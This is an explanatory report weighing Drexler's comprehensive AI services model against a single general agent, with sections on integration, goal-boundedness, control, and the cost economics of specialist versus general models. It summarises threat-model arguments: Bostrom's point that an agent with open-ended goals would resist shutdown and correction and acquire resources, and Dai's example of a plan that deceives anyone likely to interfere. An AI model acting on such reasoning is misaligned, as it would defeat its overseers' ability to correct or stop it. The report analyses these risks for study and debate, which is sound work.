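# Evidence for and against two AI futures: comprehensive AI services or a single general agent

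## What are the two futures being compared?

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that can do nearly any intellectual task a person can do. Much of the early writing on AGI pictured a single machine with something like a mind, which would learn whatever it needed and act in the world by itself. K. Eric Drexler, an engineer known mainly for his work on nanotechnology, proposed another picture in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He described general AI as a large and growing collection of services, some of which make new services, and called this model comprehensive AI services, or CAIS. He called the older picture the "AGI agent"; this report calls it the single general agent.

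### A collection of services

An AI service is a system that performs a task for a client, delivering bounded results with bounded resources in bounded time. The client need not be a person. In a self-driving car, for example, the software that recognises pedestrians serves the software that plans the car's path.

Drexler's main example is translation. A translation system takes text in one language, produces it in another, and then its job ends. It does better the more it knows, since translating a chemistry textbook requires knowledge of chemistry and translating a novel requires some grasp of human motives. A translator could therefore have superhuman knowledge of the world and still have a bounded task, with nothing to do between documents. In a 2018 talk, also called *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler described the translator in a programmer's terms, as a mathematical function from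 character strings to character strings. He would not call it an agent, however much computation happens inside the function.

Any collection of such systems will leave some tasks uncovered, but Drexler argues that it can still be general because developing a new service is itself a task that systems can perform as a service. When a request arrives that no existing service can meet, development services interpret it, ask the client about anything unclear, propose a design, then build and test it. Building may mean training a new model or connecting existing ones. Other services monitor the finished product in use and gather feedback for the next version. In Drexler's account, the collection can therefore extend itself to any task, so comprehensive services provide the generality expected of AGI even though no single service can do everything.

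The separate services need to be coordinated. In current software, an orchestrator often does this by splitting a task and assigning the pieces to other agents or services. Drexler counts such coordination as a service itself, along with giving users a seamless interface to the rest. A complete CAIS system could therefore look to its user exactly like a single assistant.

The other half of the model concerns how AI improves. Drexler assumes that advances in AI will let developers automate and speed up all human tasks, bit by bit. That includes the tasks people still do in AI research, so advances in AI will speed up the research itself, and each gain will improve the tools that produce the next one. He could already point to small examples, such as the design of neural networks. People had done this by hand until researchers built systems that found better designs by reinforcement learning,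 a training method in which a system tries actions and an algorithm adjusts it to make rewarded actions more likely. People still had to define the range of designs to search, and Drexler expected that kind of human insight to remain necessary for some time.

No system in this loop has to rewrite itself. One system might propose a network design, another train the network and a third test it. The loop continues because some of the products are better development tools. The argument depends on a distinction between learning and competence. We call a child intelligent for learning quickly and an expert intelligent for solving hard problems. These abilities are easy to confuse because people mostly learn by doing, but software developers routinely separate them. They train a system, then release a fixed version and distribute copies, which don't have to learn anything while in use.

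Drexler also thought that centralized learning would usually beat learning by individual machines. If N self-driving cars pool their recordings, they gather a given amount of experience in 1/N of the time, and each car bears 1/N of the training cost. The developer can also test the upgrade before any car receives it. A car that learned only from its own driving could not compete. Drexler concluded that "self modification" is the wrong default model for how AI systems improve.

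### A single general agent

Drexler argued against the picture of AI as a single general agent, which owes much to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal by planning and acting in some environment. Drexler grants that nobody has a sharp definition, and by this loose one many of his services are agents, including self-driving cars. The single general agent is a much more specific kind, one integrated system that can learn and perform nearly any task and that pursues open-ended, long-term goals.

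*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) describes how such goals would affect an agent's behaviour. Its orthogonality thesis holds that an agent's intelligence puts almost no limit on what it might ultimately want, so a brilliant machine might care only about calculating digits of pi. Its instrumental convergence thesis holds that agents with very different final goals would tend to adopt the same intermediate ones. An agent whose goal extends some way into the future has a reason to keep existing, even if its designers gave it no wish to survive, because it can then act to make success more likely. It has a similar reason to prevent changes to its goal, because a later version of itself with a different goal would no longer work towards the present one. Acquiring resources and greater intelligence would also help with a wide range of goals.

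*Intelligence explosion microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) examines how such a machine might become so capable. It takes up an idea, published by the mathematician I. J. Good in the 1960s, that a sufficiently advanced machine could build a smarter version of itself, which could build a smarter one still, and that the process might continue until the result vastly exceeded human intelligence. For Yudkowsky, the key unknown is the return on each round of reinvestment, meaning how much more ability a system gains by using its existing ability to improve its hardware and algorithms. Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson had debated the speed of this process at length online in late 2008.

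AI improves AI in both futures, and the term "recursive self-improvement" does little to separate them. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses it both for an AI that improves its own files and for one that builds an entirely new system. Drexler distinguishes the two futures by where the capacity to develop new abilities is located. In CAIS it is in visible components, with the development tools kept separate from the products, whereas in the single general agent it is hidden inside one opaque system that modifies itself and pursues goals in the world.

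Drexler expected that somebody would probably build a single general agent unless others actively prevented it, and he saw no clear line between safe services and unsafe agents. But he claimed that broad services would come first, or easily could, and that people who had them would see little practical reason to take on the harder and riskier project of building such an agent. He both predicted and recommended the services path, which complicates any test of the model because only the prediction can turn out true or false.

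### Integration, goals and control

Drexler's description of the AGI agent combines several properties, and a real system may have some without the others. Three questions separate these properties: how integrated AI systems are, how open-ended their goals are, and how few parties control them. Drexler's exchanges with early critics of his report were already about the first two questions, mostly integration.

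Integration is the degree to which abilities are combined in one jointly trained system instead of separate parts with visible interfaces. It tends to rise with end-to-end training, in which developers train a whole system on the final result, without hand-designed intermediate parts. A speech translator trained this way can turn French audio into English text without producing a French transcript that someone could check. Drexler did not object to using end-to-end training for a given task, but he doubted that it made sense for everything at once. In his talk, he asked what reward could cover organic chemistry, ancient Greek and tennis-playing robots together.

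Foundation models have since made the question more pressing. These are large models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, that developers train on broad data and can then adapt to many tasks. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* pointed out that the 2019 report neglected them, and Drexler extended his framework to cover them in a 2023 revision, *Reframing Superintelligence + LLMs + 4 years*.

An open-ended goal is one with no built-in limit of time, resources or scope. Even a goal with a narrow subject can be open-ended. Drexler recalls a remark that Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, made around 1990: a machine with the goal of playing the best possible game of chess could pursue it by turning every resource within reach into chess-playing machinery. The goal of playing a good game in two hours on one computer does not allow this. Large projects can be made up of bounded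 tasks, and Drexler thinks that essentially all practical tasks are bounded or could be, including selecting, monitoring and upgrading other services. He accepts Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that any level of intelligence can go with any goal, and infers that a very high level can go with a modest, finite one.

Concentration of control concerns people and institutions as much as machines. Drexler held that automated AI research is compatible with both strong and weak centralisation, so CAIS by itself does not determine who would be in charge. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) defined a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, and added that it "need not be monolithic". A democratic world republic containing an enormous variety of independent agents could qualify. One government or company might own every service in a CAIS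 world, or many rival owners might each run a copy of the same general agent.

These matters are easy to confuse. The blogger Scott Alexander once described the AI researcher Richard Ngo's position as similar to Drexler's. Ngo objected that Drexler focuses mainly on modularity, whereas Ngo expects unified AGIs that do not divide into modules. Alexander highlighted Ngo's comment in *Open Thread 208*.

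A company could train one foundation model and sell it as a translator, a coder and a tutor. Integration is very high because all three products run on the same trained network. The tutor uses the same knowledge of French as the translator and the same knowledge of programming as the coder, and no engineer could say where in the network one ability ends and the next begins. Yet the translator stops after returning a document, the coder works within a spending limit on a faulty program until the program passes its tests or the money runs out, and the tutor gives a one-hour lesson. As sold, each is an AI service by Drexler's definition, and the coder is also an agent because it plans and acts. Control is highly concentrated if the company keeps the model to itself, and much less so if it publishes the weights, the numbers that make up the trained network, for anyone to run.

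The opposite combination, separate services with an open-ended goal, is just as easy to construct. Someone could connect forecasting, writing and trading services under an orchestrator and set the system to increase a bank balance for as long as it can. An engineer could still read the messages that pass between the services. Drexler singles out adaptive money-maximisers with open-ended goals as a particularly difficult problem.

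The two futures differ in where the danger would come from and what people could do about it. An agent with an open-ended goal has the reasons Bostrom gives to resist shutdown and correction, so its makers would need to get the goal right before the agent became powerful enough to defend it. A system with a short, finite job has much less to gain from resisting, and Drexler argues that grabbing resources would only waste effort it needs for the task. If the parts are separate, engineers can also test each one before release, restrict the information it receives, and have one system criticise another's proposals. High integration removes some of these checks even if the goals stay bounded, and concentrated control leaves fewer outsiders able to insist on the others. Drexler also describes dangers in CAIS. Services could help malicious people or make harmful products more addictive. They could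 interact in ways that amount to an agent nobody designed, or somebody could use them to build the kind of agent that CAIS was supposed to make unnecessary.

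## Which observations would favour one future over the other?

An observation favours one future only if it is more probable in that future than in the other. The usual measure is the likelihood ratio, which is the observation's probability under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other. Suppose someone thinks services and a single general agent are equally likely, odds of 1 to 1. They then learn that the best AI product on the market consists of several separately trained models, and judge that this had a probability of 0.6 if services are the future and 0.3 if a single agent is. The likelihood ratio is 0.6/0.3 = 2, and multiplying the starting odds by it gives 2 to 1 in favour of services, or a probability of two thirds. Someone who started with odds of 1 to 4 for services would move to 1 to 2 and still think a single agent more likely.

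If the best product instead turned out to be one model, that would favour the single-agent future. The probability of this finding would be 0.4 under services and 0.7 under a single agent, so even odds would move to 4 to 7, or about a 36% chance of services.

The likelihood ratio compares only two hypotheses, and both may be poor. An observation with probabilities of 0.02 and 0.01 under the two hypotheses has a ratio of 2, but it mostly suggests that neither describes the world well. Both could easily be wrong here, since a highly integrated system might have bounded goals. It is therefore safer to judge evidence separately on integration, goals and control. Observations with a common cause are also not independent, so ten products built on the same model are closer to one observation than to ten.

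Much of the evidence people cite in this debate is about equally likely under either future. Even the success of AI services is weak evidence, because two of Drexler's main critics also expected services to come first, though they doubted that services would stay ahead. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who wrote a detailed summary of the 2019 report, thought that structured systems would be available sooner and need less computing power. Richard Ngo, in *Comments on CAIS*, was sympathetic to the claim that services would replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before any single superhuman AGI existed. He imagined a system that learned from court documents to imitate lawyers well enough to replace most of them, without understanding law as they do.

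### One system or many parts

Drexler expects separate services to prevail over a single agent because he thinks most knowledge comes in blocks that depend little on one another. A company may need organic chemistry, financial management and customer relations, but different people can learn these at the same time, and whoever coordinates them needs only a fraction of what each one knows. In an exchange with Shah, Drexler said that direct links between skills such as organic synthesis, celestial mechanics and ancient Greek are likely to be sparse for machines too, because he thought the sparseness came from the tasks and not from the limits of human brains. If he is right, a system would gain little from learning everything together.

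Drexler also expects modular systems to generalise better. Children chasing balls are rare on roads and common in playgrounds, so a car that learned about people only from driving might respond badly to them. It would do better with a model of human behaviour trained in many settings. A system for theoretical physics might struggle to discover mathematics that a specialised mathematics system could supply. No single service needs every ability, and development services can add whatever is missing. He concludes that a unified agent offers no compelling value, since it would need all the same functions and would only hide them.

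One of his examples of specialisation is hard to classify. In a translation system that Noam Shazeer and colleagues described in 2017, a managing component sent sentence fragments to a few small networks from a pool of thousands. During training, these networks came to specialise in different aspects of language without anyone assigning them roles. Dividing the labour evidently helped, so the example is evidence for specialisation. But it does little to show that abilities will sit in separate services, because the specialists developed inside one jointly trained system.

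Shah drew a different lesson from deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. In computer vision and language processing, end-to-end training had overtaken systems that engineers assembled from parts, and he thought the same was starting to happen in robotics. About two years after his summary, he stated the claim more carefully, saying that each task has a threshold of data, model size and computing power above which an integrated system does better, at least on inputs like those in its training. Below that threshold, he said, the structured system usually does better, and harder tasks have higher thresholds.

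This implies that, at any given time, structured systems perform the most complex tasks that AI can manage. As resources grow, integrated systems take over those tasks, and engineers build structured systems for harder ones. Shah expected this pattern to continue until AI reached human level and a little beyond. He agreed that structured systems would cope better with unfamiliar inputs. He suspected that the sparse links between subjects reflected human cognitive limits, but said he didn't know how to argue for this.

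Drexler repeated his doubts about training everything end to end and replied that any mechanism that integrates skills inside an agent could presumably integrate services too. Services could exchange vectors, the lists of numbers in which neural networks represent meaning, and developers could jointly tune services that often work together. Shah objected that this would make the services more opaque and so remove the safety advantages of keeping them apart. The reply also makes Drexler's model harder to test, because if services can merge this far and still count as services, very few findings about integration could count against it. A useful forecast has to require separate parts with interfaces that people can inspect.

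The comparison also has to follow the same task over time, because people will be giving AI harder work in later years. Suppose that in 2026 the best way to prepare a company's accounts is to have an orchestrator direct five specialist models. Drexler and Shah could both have predicted that. The evidence would favour Shah's view if one larger model did the same job better in 2028 without the specialists, and Drexler's if the specialists kept their lead through several generations of larger models.

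Ngo objects that some work is hard to divide among services. While writing his comments, he had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, which came from conversations and reading, drew on much of his background knowledge, and changed as he wrote. He couldn't see how one service would understand the ideas and another write the essay. Ngo accepts that an AGI might have modules, but he thinks that requiring people to specify the modules' roles, or even understand them, would leave a system unable to compete with one that learned its own internal structure. Without such a requirement, one could call each lobe of the human brain a service.

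Ngo adds that people reuse most of the same mental faculties across tasks. If many services need similar faculties, it would probably be more efficient to combine them in one system, especially one that could learn new tasks quickly without retraining. The economist Robin Hanson sides with Drexler in doubting that combining them would be more efficient. Ngo sums up his case as a dilemma: powerful services are hard to make individually safe, and weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

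The report's example of engineering design suggests how Drexler would answer. One component discusses the client's wishes, and another turns them into technical specifications. A third repeatedly generates, simulates and scores designs, and a shared library stores them for reuse. Each part could be superhuman at its job, but none has the job of improving itself or steering the world. Human engineers already organise design roughly this way. The example works because the written specification is a natural handover point. Ngo's essay has no obvious equivalent, so the informative experiments would compare divided and undivided work on jobs like Ngo's. We would learn less from a system that successfully divides work into plainly separate pieces, because Ngo never denied that some tasks decompose.

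### From tools to agents

A highly integrated system might still do only what people ask and then stop. In the 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern argues that tool AIs, which work out the best action but only show it to a person, will tend to lose out to agent AIs, which carry it out themselves.

Part of the argument is economic. If a human supervisor accounts for half the delay in each decision of a trading system, faster software can never make the whole process more than twice as fast. Once the software's half of a ten-second decision shrinks to half a second, the human accounts for five of the remaining 5.5 seconds, and the case for removing that person is much stronger. Something similar happened in computer-assisted chess. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to check for blunders. Later, players mainly chose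 among moves that the computer suggested. From around 2007, according to Gwern, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

The essay also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools. An algorithm that learns to choose actions can learn to choose which data to study, how long to compute and when to consult an outside database. Similarly, a clinical trial that adapts to early results can often reach an answer with a fraction of the patients that a fixed trial needs. Gwern also offers a short proof that agents can do at least as well as tools. An agent can always decline to act, which makes it a tool. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting is unhelpful. It also ignores the harm a wrong action can do, although the essay acknowledges that regulation, fear of rare disasters and the risk of many systems failing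 together could slow adoption.

Drexler accepts the economic argument where speed decides the outcome, as in missile defence and financial trading. He thinks it is much weaker for strategic decisions, which leave more time and carry higher stakes. An AI that can make excellent decisions can also offer excellent options, and a leader in a hurry could choose from a short list by instinct. People can also deliberate slowly over a strategy that demands a very fast response. The United States has planned and revised its nuclear strategy over decades, even though it provides for immediate retaliation. He therefore expects senior decision makers to keep their authority unless somebody removes them by force.

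Ngo expects companies to replace their decision makers too, for the sake of efficiency. A company has no reason to keep a chief executive who can improve neither one AI's strategic advice nor another AI's execution of it. Its narrow systems may then merge into one that makes decisions and acts on them, perhaps with a goal such as maximising shareholder value. *Comments on CAIS* reports that Drexler agrees this would be dangerous and considers it more relevant than other threats. The scenario is a problem for the claim that agents offer no compelling value, because an agent that makes money without supervision could be very valuable to its owner even if services could meet all of society's practical needs.

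Still, a tool can become an agent without becoming a single general agent. Drexler's services include agents that act without asking permission at each step. Shah pointed out that separate services could also supply the improvements in thinking that Gwern expects agents to make in themselves. And an agent might be a thin layer of control over a large model that learned nearly everything from fixed data, in which case acting would contribute little to its intelligence. A rise in the number of autonomous agents is therefore almost useless as evidence. It would be more informative if their owners stopped setting time limits, budgets and narrow scopes, or gave them goals with no end point.

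### How large is the gap?

Drexler hopes superhuman services will arrive before dangerous agents, so that people can use the services to prepare defences. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who had read drafts of Drexler's report, asked why there would be time to prepare. If someone can connect a planning service to one that carries out plans, and connect both to the internet, a general agent could arrive almost immediately after the services.

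The report says that building an AGI agent is widely thought to require conceptual breakthroughs, whereas services grow out of ordinary development. Shah's proposed reason was that current methods produced systems that optimised over limited periods, and it wasn't clear how to train one to plan over very long periods. For example, a planner might think for an hour and then stop, while an executor carried out only the next step. Neither would have a long-term goal, so Shah at first said that the combination wouldn't seek things like resources or self-preservation.

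Dai answered that an hour of planning could still produce a plan that took years to carry out. Someone who asked for a cure for cancer might get a plan that included deceiving anyone likely to interfere. Shah conceded that he had been wrong. The dangerous subgoals would then be in the plan rather than in either service, which he felt would be easier to deal with, though he couldn't fully explain why. People can read a plan and reject it, but Dai had in mind a builder in a hurry who removes that step. Shah agreed that the gap was an important crux and that the report's arguments were too weak to settle it. Dai thought most of them showed only that agents would not come *before* services.

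Ngo raises a related problem about the service that coordinates the others. To combine them for arbitrary new tasks, it would need broad knowledge of the world and might have to monitor complex plans from start to finish. If it had goals of its own, it could use the other services to pursue them. Ngo guesses that Drexler, who counts coordination as bounded work, would divide the coordinator into bounded services. That raises again the disputed question of how well divided systems compete.

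People can measure the gap between the date when services can do most kinds of cognitive work and the date when somebody assembles them into an agent that pursues a broad goal over months. The amount of extra work this takes matters as much as the time. Dai was right if a small team can do it with existing models and a simple program that keeps calling them, while the report was right if it takes a new training method and years of research. If the technology were ready but laws or caution had held people back, a long delay would support Drexler's recommendation more than his claim about difficulty.

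### What counts as one system?

People can disagree about which future the same AI products belong to. In 2023 Matthew Barnett, who wrote *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, credited Drexler with predicting millions of AIs instead of one huge system that acts as a unified entity. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo disagreed. He said that all copies of ChatGPT ran on the same model, with the same memories and largely the same values. He added that the field could have developed into a world of modular services, but had produced three big labs with three big foundation models.

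Barnett accepted that identical copies were a significant point against Drexler. But he argued that GPT-4, then the model behind ChatGPT, did not plot with other instances of itself to achieve long-term goals, and he called it a bounded service, exactly what Drexler had described. Kokotajlo thought that this reflected business strategy more than the nature of the models, and that the trend was towards agents.

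Their evidence bears on different questions, so both men could be right about the facts. Shared weights and broad abilities are evidence of integration, the absence of plotting concerns goals, and the number of labs concerns control, which Drexler's model leaves open. Both would count one observation in favour of Drexler's forecast. Kokotajlo agreed that if different companies came to own millions of differently tuned versions of the largest models, the result would be somewhat similar to what Drexler predicted. He saw no sign of this for the largest models, though something like it was happening with smaller ones such as Llama. The two also discussed betting on whether future AIs would act as a unified entity.

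### Drexler's review of his own report

Drexler reviewed the report almost section by section in 2023 and judged that its abstract model fitted reality quite well, although large language models were very different from anything he had anticipated. Developers were using AI to improve AI, for instance by training one model on feedback from another, and no system had to modify itself. Learning and use were still separate stages. Models had very broad knowledge and could apply it to short, specific tasks.

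He had to concede on integration, because he had envisioned specialised systems providing specialised services, and a single general technology now provided many different ones. He responded that general ability makes specialisation easier, since developers can adapt one broad model to a focused role by further training or just instructions. This explanation is reasonable, but he gave it after the fact. A reader of the 2019 report would probably have given a low probability to one model that translates, writes code and answers medical questions. A fair score for the original forecast has to use that low probability, even if his revised account makes the same observation unsurprising.

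He also conceded that language models had undercut, "significantly (but not decisively)", the report's argument that a unified agent would be more complex than a collection of services. They showed how one system could have broad abilities without that extra complexity. He now thought that general agents might be more directly accessible than he had believed, although services had made them less valuable. A model without goals of its own could be prompted to play the part of an agent that had them. These concessions move him closer to Dai on the size of the gap but leave his claim about the value of agents mostly intact.

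Drexler wrote at the end of the review that the best language systems for general applications would very likely use multiple models, even for tasks centred on language. He expected the most versatile services to interpret people's intentions and coordinate other models. He thought services that deal with people would become functionally equivalent to aligned general agents, but that their bounded goals would make their failures milder. He expected misaligned humans to be the main threat.

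The expectation about multiple models can count against him if it fails. The one about functional equivalents makes his view harder to test, because it means we can't distinguish the two futures by a product's outward behaviour. We have to look at how the product works inside and what happens when a task ends. In several of his verdicts, he says only that events are "consistent with" the report. That is a weaker claim than a high likelihood ratio, since the same events may be just as consistent with the rival picture.

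In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a later retrospective, Drexler says that compound systems, which combine several components, have become dominant and that orchestration is now central. He describes "agentic" workflows as ways to organize task-focused behaviour, but grants that someone may still develop unified agents. As evidence, he cites a 2024 statement by Berkeley AI Research that the best results increasingly came from compound systems. This supports his view of integration only where the components are different models, because an orchestrator that calls the same model twenty times divides the work but leaves the abilities in one place. Drexler also presents the essay as conditional analysis rather than prediction, so other people will have to turn most of it into forecasts.

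### Observations and what they would mean

The table lists what each side should expect if its arguments are right. Under "single general agent", it includes the critics' view that integrated systems gradually replace services. The last column gives the question each observation bears on, and marks observations that cannot distinguish between the two futures as uninformative.

| Observation | If services prevail | If a single general agent prevails | Bears on |
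|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of covering many tasks | Specialist models stay cheaper for the same quality | One broad model replaces most specialists | Integration |
| Training in one field and skill in distant fields | Little improvement | Broad improvement | Integration |
| The same complex task over several generations of models | A system of separate parts keeps its lead | One model overtakes it | Integration |
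| Models inside the leading general products | Several different models with visible handovers | One model, or many copies of it | Integration |
| Dividing work that needs an overall view | Little or no loss of quality | Clear loss compared with one system | Integration |
| Order of arrival | Broad automation comes before general reasoning in any one system | General reasoning comes first (though Ngo and Shah also expected services first) | Integration |
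| Limits on deployed agents | Time, budget and scope limits remain as ability grows | Owners drop the limits and set standing goals | Goals |
| Strategic decisions | People choose among options that AI proposes | People hand over the decisions | Goals |
| Networks of services | They stop when their tasks end | They pursue aims that outlast any one task | Goals |
| Work needed to turn services into a general agent | New methods and a long delay | Simple connecting software and a short delay | Integration and goals |
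| Number of owners of leading systems | Few or many | Few or many, since rivals could each run an agent | Control; uninformative between the two futures |
| Wider automation of jobs | Yes | Yes | Uninformative |
| AI speeds up AI research | Yes | Yes | Uninformative |
| More agents that act without approval at each step | Yes | Yes | Uninformative |
| Products that look like a single assistant | Yes | Yes | Uninformative |

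## Is it cheaper to automate many tasks with one system?

Ngo expected services that need similar faculties to merge, because merging would be more efficient. Drexler saw no compelling value in a merged system. Both claims are partly about cost, which is easier to observe than most things in this debate. If one broad model can do the work of a hundred specialized models for less money, most companies will buy it, regardless of Drexler's other arguments.

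### Economies of scope

Economies of scope are savings from producing several outputs together instead of separately. An airline gets them by carrying freight beneath its passengers, because one flight does both jobs. Economies of scale come from producing more of the same output, as when the airline fills more seats.

The economists John Panzar and Robert Willig coined the term in the 1970s and wrote about it in *Economies of scope* (1981). The standard measure adds up the costs of producing each output alone, subtracts the cost of producing them together, and divides the result by the joint cost:

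(cost of A alone + cost of B alone − joint cost) / joint cost

Suppose a company wants software to answer customers' emails and check invoices. Two specialist systems would cost $60,000 and $50,000, or $110,000 in total, while one system that does both would cost $80,000. The separate systems would therefore cost $30,000 more than the joint one, a difference of 37.5%.

The value can also be negative. The joint system might need a much larger model than either job does, and each change that improves its handling of emails might make it worse at invoices, so engineers would have to retest everything. If this raised the joint cost to $130,000, the measure would be (60 + 50 − 130)/130, or about −0.15. Economists call this a diseconomy of scope, and the company should buy the two specialized systems instead.

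Whether one system is cheaper depends on the alternative. *Off-Balance Sheet Activities and Scope Economies in U.S. Banking* (2023) notes that the conventional measure of scope economies compares a real bank with hypothetical banks that each produce a single output. The paper uses less extreme comparisons because they are more realistic. The same problem arises with AI. Hardly anyone who wants an invoice checker would train one from scratch, so comparing a single system with specialists built that way exaggerates the saving. The comparison also has to hold quality fixed, since otherwise worse work could pass for a saving.

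### Training

Developers usually build a foundation model in two stages. They spend most of the money on pretraining it on broad data, then fine-tune it for particular work with much less data and computing power. In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, Vipra and Korinek (2023) expected very large economies of scope, since one model could, with minor changes, plan a holiday or find errors in code. They cited an estimate that training GPT-4 cost more than $100 million, which can be spread across every product built on the model.

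The saving from using one system depends on what separate specialists would cost. Suppose pretraining costs 100 and each adaptation costs 1, so one system adapted to ten tasks costs 110. If every specialist needed its own pretraining run of the same size, ten would cost 1,010, and the measure would be 900/110, or about 8.2. But a system that only checks invoices may not need training on organic chemistry. If developers could build each specialist for 8, ten would cost 80, and the measure would fall to about −0.27. The two approaches break even when each specialist costs 11. Drexler's claim that distant subjects share few direct links amounts, in these terms, to a claim that good specialists are cheap to build.

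Researchers have measured this only on a small scale. *Altair-Nidhogg* (2026) compared four small specialist decision-making models with one joint model. The specialists together went through 13,998 rows of training data per pass, about 2.5 times the joint model's 5,544. But specialists need less additional training when a job is added later. A fifth specialist of average size would need about 3,500 rows per pass, while the joint model would have to go through its old data again along with the new. This difference is relevant to Drexler's collection of services, which grows by adding new ones. However, developers who fine-tune a foundation model don't have to repeat its pretraining, and the models in this study were so small that one graphics card could train them in minutes.

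The same study also tried merging, or combining the weights of trained specialist models into one model. A merge takes seconds and needs no training data, but finding a good one requires testing many. Merging is hard to classify as one system or several, because the specialists are trained separately but their abilities end up in one network.

*KALAVAI* (2026) compared a set of specialist language models with a single jointly trained model, using the same total computing budget and models of 410 million and one billion parameters (weights). Each specialist had trained on only one subject, so on a test that mixed several subjects it improved on the starting model by only about 9%, while the joint model improved by about 16%. But when a router sent each piece of text to the right specialist, the combined system matched the specialists in code, science and fiction, and its overall gain also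 works out to roughly 16%. At this size, the two approaches performed about equally well for the same amount of computing.

A compromise may be cheaper than either a single general model or many separately built specialists. *Optimal Splitting of Language Models from Mixtures to Specialized Domains* (2026) trained one model on everything, then split it into copies that each continued training on their own domain. Splitting at the best point improved performance by 2%, enough to match models that cost twice as much to run. The copies could also train at different times and on less specialised hardware. In this case, the economies of scope seem to come early in training and run out later. This fits Drexler's revised view, that general ability makes specialisation easier, better than it fits his 2019 picture of separately built specialists.

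Specialised pretraining can also waste money. RETFound, a model with 303 million parameters, learned from images of the retina before developers adapted it to particular diagnoses. *When Do Domain-Specific Foundation Models Justify Their Cost?* (2025) compared it with models a tenth of its size that had been pretrained on ordinary photographs. RETFound did better only at grading diabetic eye disease, the hardest of the four tasks. A model with general pretraining can therefore be smaller and cheaper than a specialised one, as here.

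### Running

A developer pays to train a model once but pays to run it every time somebody uses it. A broad model contains knowledge that a simple request doesn't need, so it can be cheaper to train than several specialized models but more expensive to run.

The specialist vision models in *Multimodality as Supervision* (2026) learn from data gathered where they will work, so each new place requires another training run. But a small specialist could match or beat a general model that took four times as much computation to run. Suppose the general model costs $4 per thousand uses and the specialist costs $1. A specialist that cost $3,000 to train would then pay for itself after a million uses. Training one probably makes sense for a hospital that analyses ten million images a year, but not for a village clinic.

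Falling prices can raise this break-even point. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026) reports that the quality-adjusted price of language models fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026. If both running costs in the example fell by 80%, the saving would shrink from $3 to 60 cents per thousand uses, and the specialist would need five million uses to pay for itself unless training became cheaper too. But *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a 1% fall in price raises use by slightly more than 1% in the short run. If that held for an 80% fall, use would grow about fivefold, and the specialist would pay for itself in roughly the same time as before. The estimate is preliminary and covers only the short run, but it is a reason not to assume that cheap general models will make specialists pointless.

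General models differ widely in price. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (Kaliaperumal, 2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI charged $5 per million input tokens (pieces of text) and $30 per million output tokens for GPT-5.5, its flagship from eleven weeks earlier. Its new budget model, GPT-5.6 Luna, cost $1 and $6. A request with 1,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens would cost 2 cents on GPT-5.5 and 0.4 cents on Luna. A million such requests a month would cost $20,000 on GPT-5.5 and $4,000 on Luna.

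On OpenAI's own tests, Luna beat GPT-5.5 on 9 of 23 benchmarks, including 7 of the 10 that covered professional and agentic work. It did much worse at recalling details from long documents, scoring 41% against GPT-5.5's 81.5%. A company might therefore send most work to Luna and keep the more expensive GPT-5.5 for long documents. The price gap is evidence that one model need not do everything. But Luna is a general model too, so the gap doesn't show whether a model for law and a model for chemistry would be cheaper than one model for both. Prices can also be a poor guide to costs. In *Concentrating Intelligence*, a revision of their 2023 paper, Korinek and Vipra (2024) mention observers who thought that the leading labs' prices barely covered the cost of running the models, excluding training.

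Kaliaperumal also calculated what a buyer could gain by choosing between six models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The best single model averaged 97.6% of the top score across fourteen benchmarks, and switching between two models was enough to get the top score on all of them. Choosing the cheapest model within one point of the best saved only 5% of the cost of always choosing the best one. These results make a weak economic case for a large collection of models. However, the calculation probably understates the savings on a company's ordinary mixture of easy and difficult work, because the benchmarks were mostly hard and it chose one model per benchmark instead of one per request.

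In *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI*, Belova, Kansal and colleagues (2026) propose "societies" of small specialist models, each trained on carefully chosen material from one field. For example, a small general model would split a question about a new drug into parts and send them to a legal model and a biochemistry model. Only the models needed for that question would run, and some could run on a phone. An organisation could replace the legal model without retraining the others. Belova and colleagues argue that running models now uses more energy than training them, so they expect the savings to be very large.

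This is close to Drexler's original picture, but it is a proposal, not a measurement of a working economy. Each domain would need its own structured knowledge for specialists to learn from, such as maps of medical facts or formal rules of law. Building and maintaining that knowledge could be expensive where experts disagree or the rules keep changing. A single model can also achieve part of the same saving. Developers train a mixture-of-experts model, such as Kimi K3, as a whole, but it uses only part of its network for each piece of text.

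The price of a token is also a poor guide to the price of a finished job. The OECD notes that agents can use orders of magnitude more tokens per task than simple chat does, so the cost of using AI can rise while the price per token falls. A cheap specialist that needs ten attempts may cost more than an expensive model that needs one. (The messages that several agents send each other cost money too.)

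### Firms, contracts and data

Even if one model were cheaper to train and run, a company might still prefer to buy separate services, for the same reasons that it buys office chairs instead of making them. Robin Hanson applied this kind of reasoning in *How Lumpy AI Services?*, a 2019 post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He calls a service lumpy if it covers a wide set of tasks that would be much less efficient to split up. He thought Drexler's critics were predicting very large lumps without paying enough attention to what economists know about why firms are large or small.

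Hanson compares the critics to Marx and Engels, who expected capitalism to leave each industry with one main monopolist, and the monopolists to merge until a few giants ran nearly everything. He says most scholars today don't expect unregulated firms to become that large, though many people still find the idea plausible. He thinks beginners make a similar mistake about software when they overestimate how easy it is to build a large system with little internal structure.

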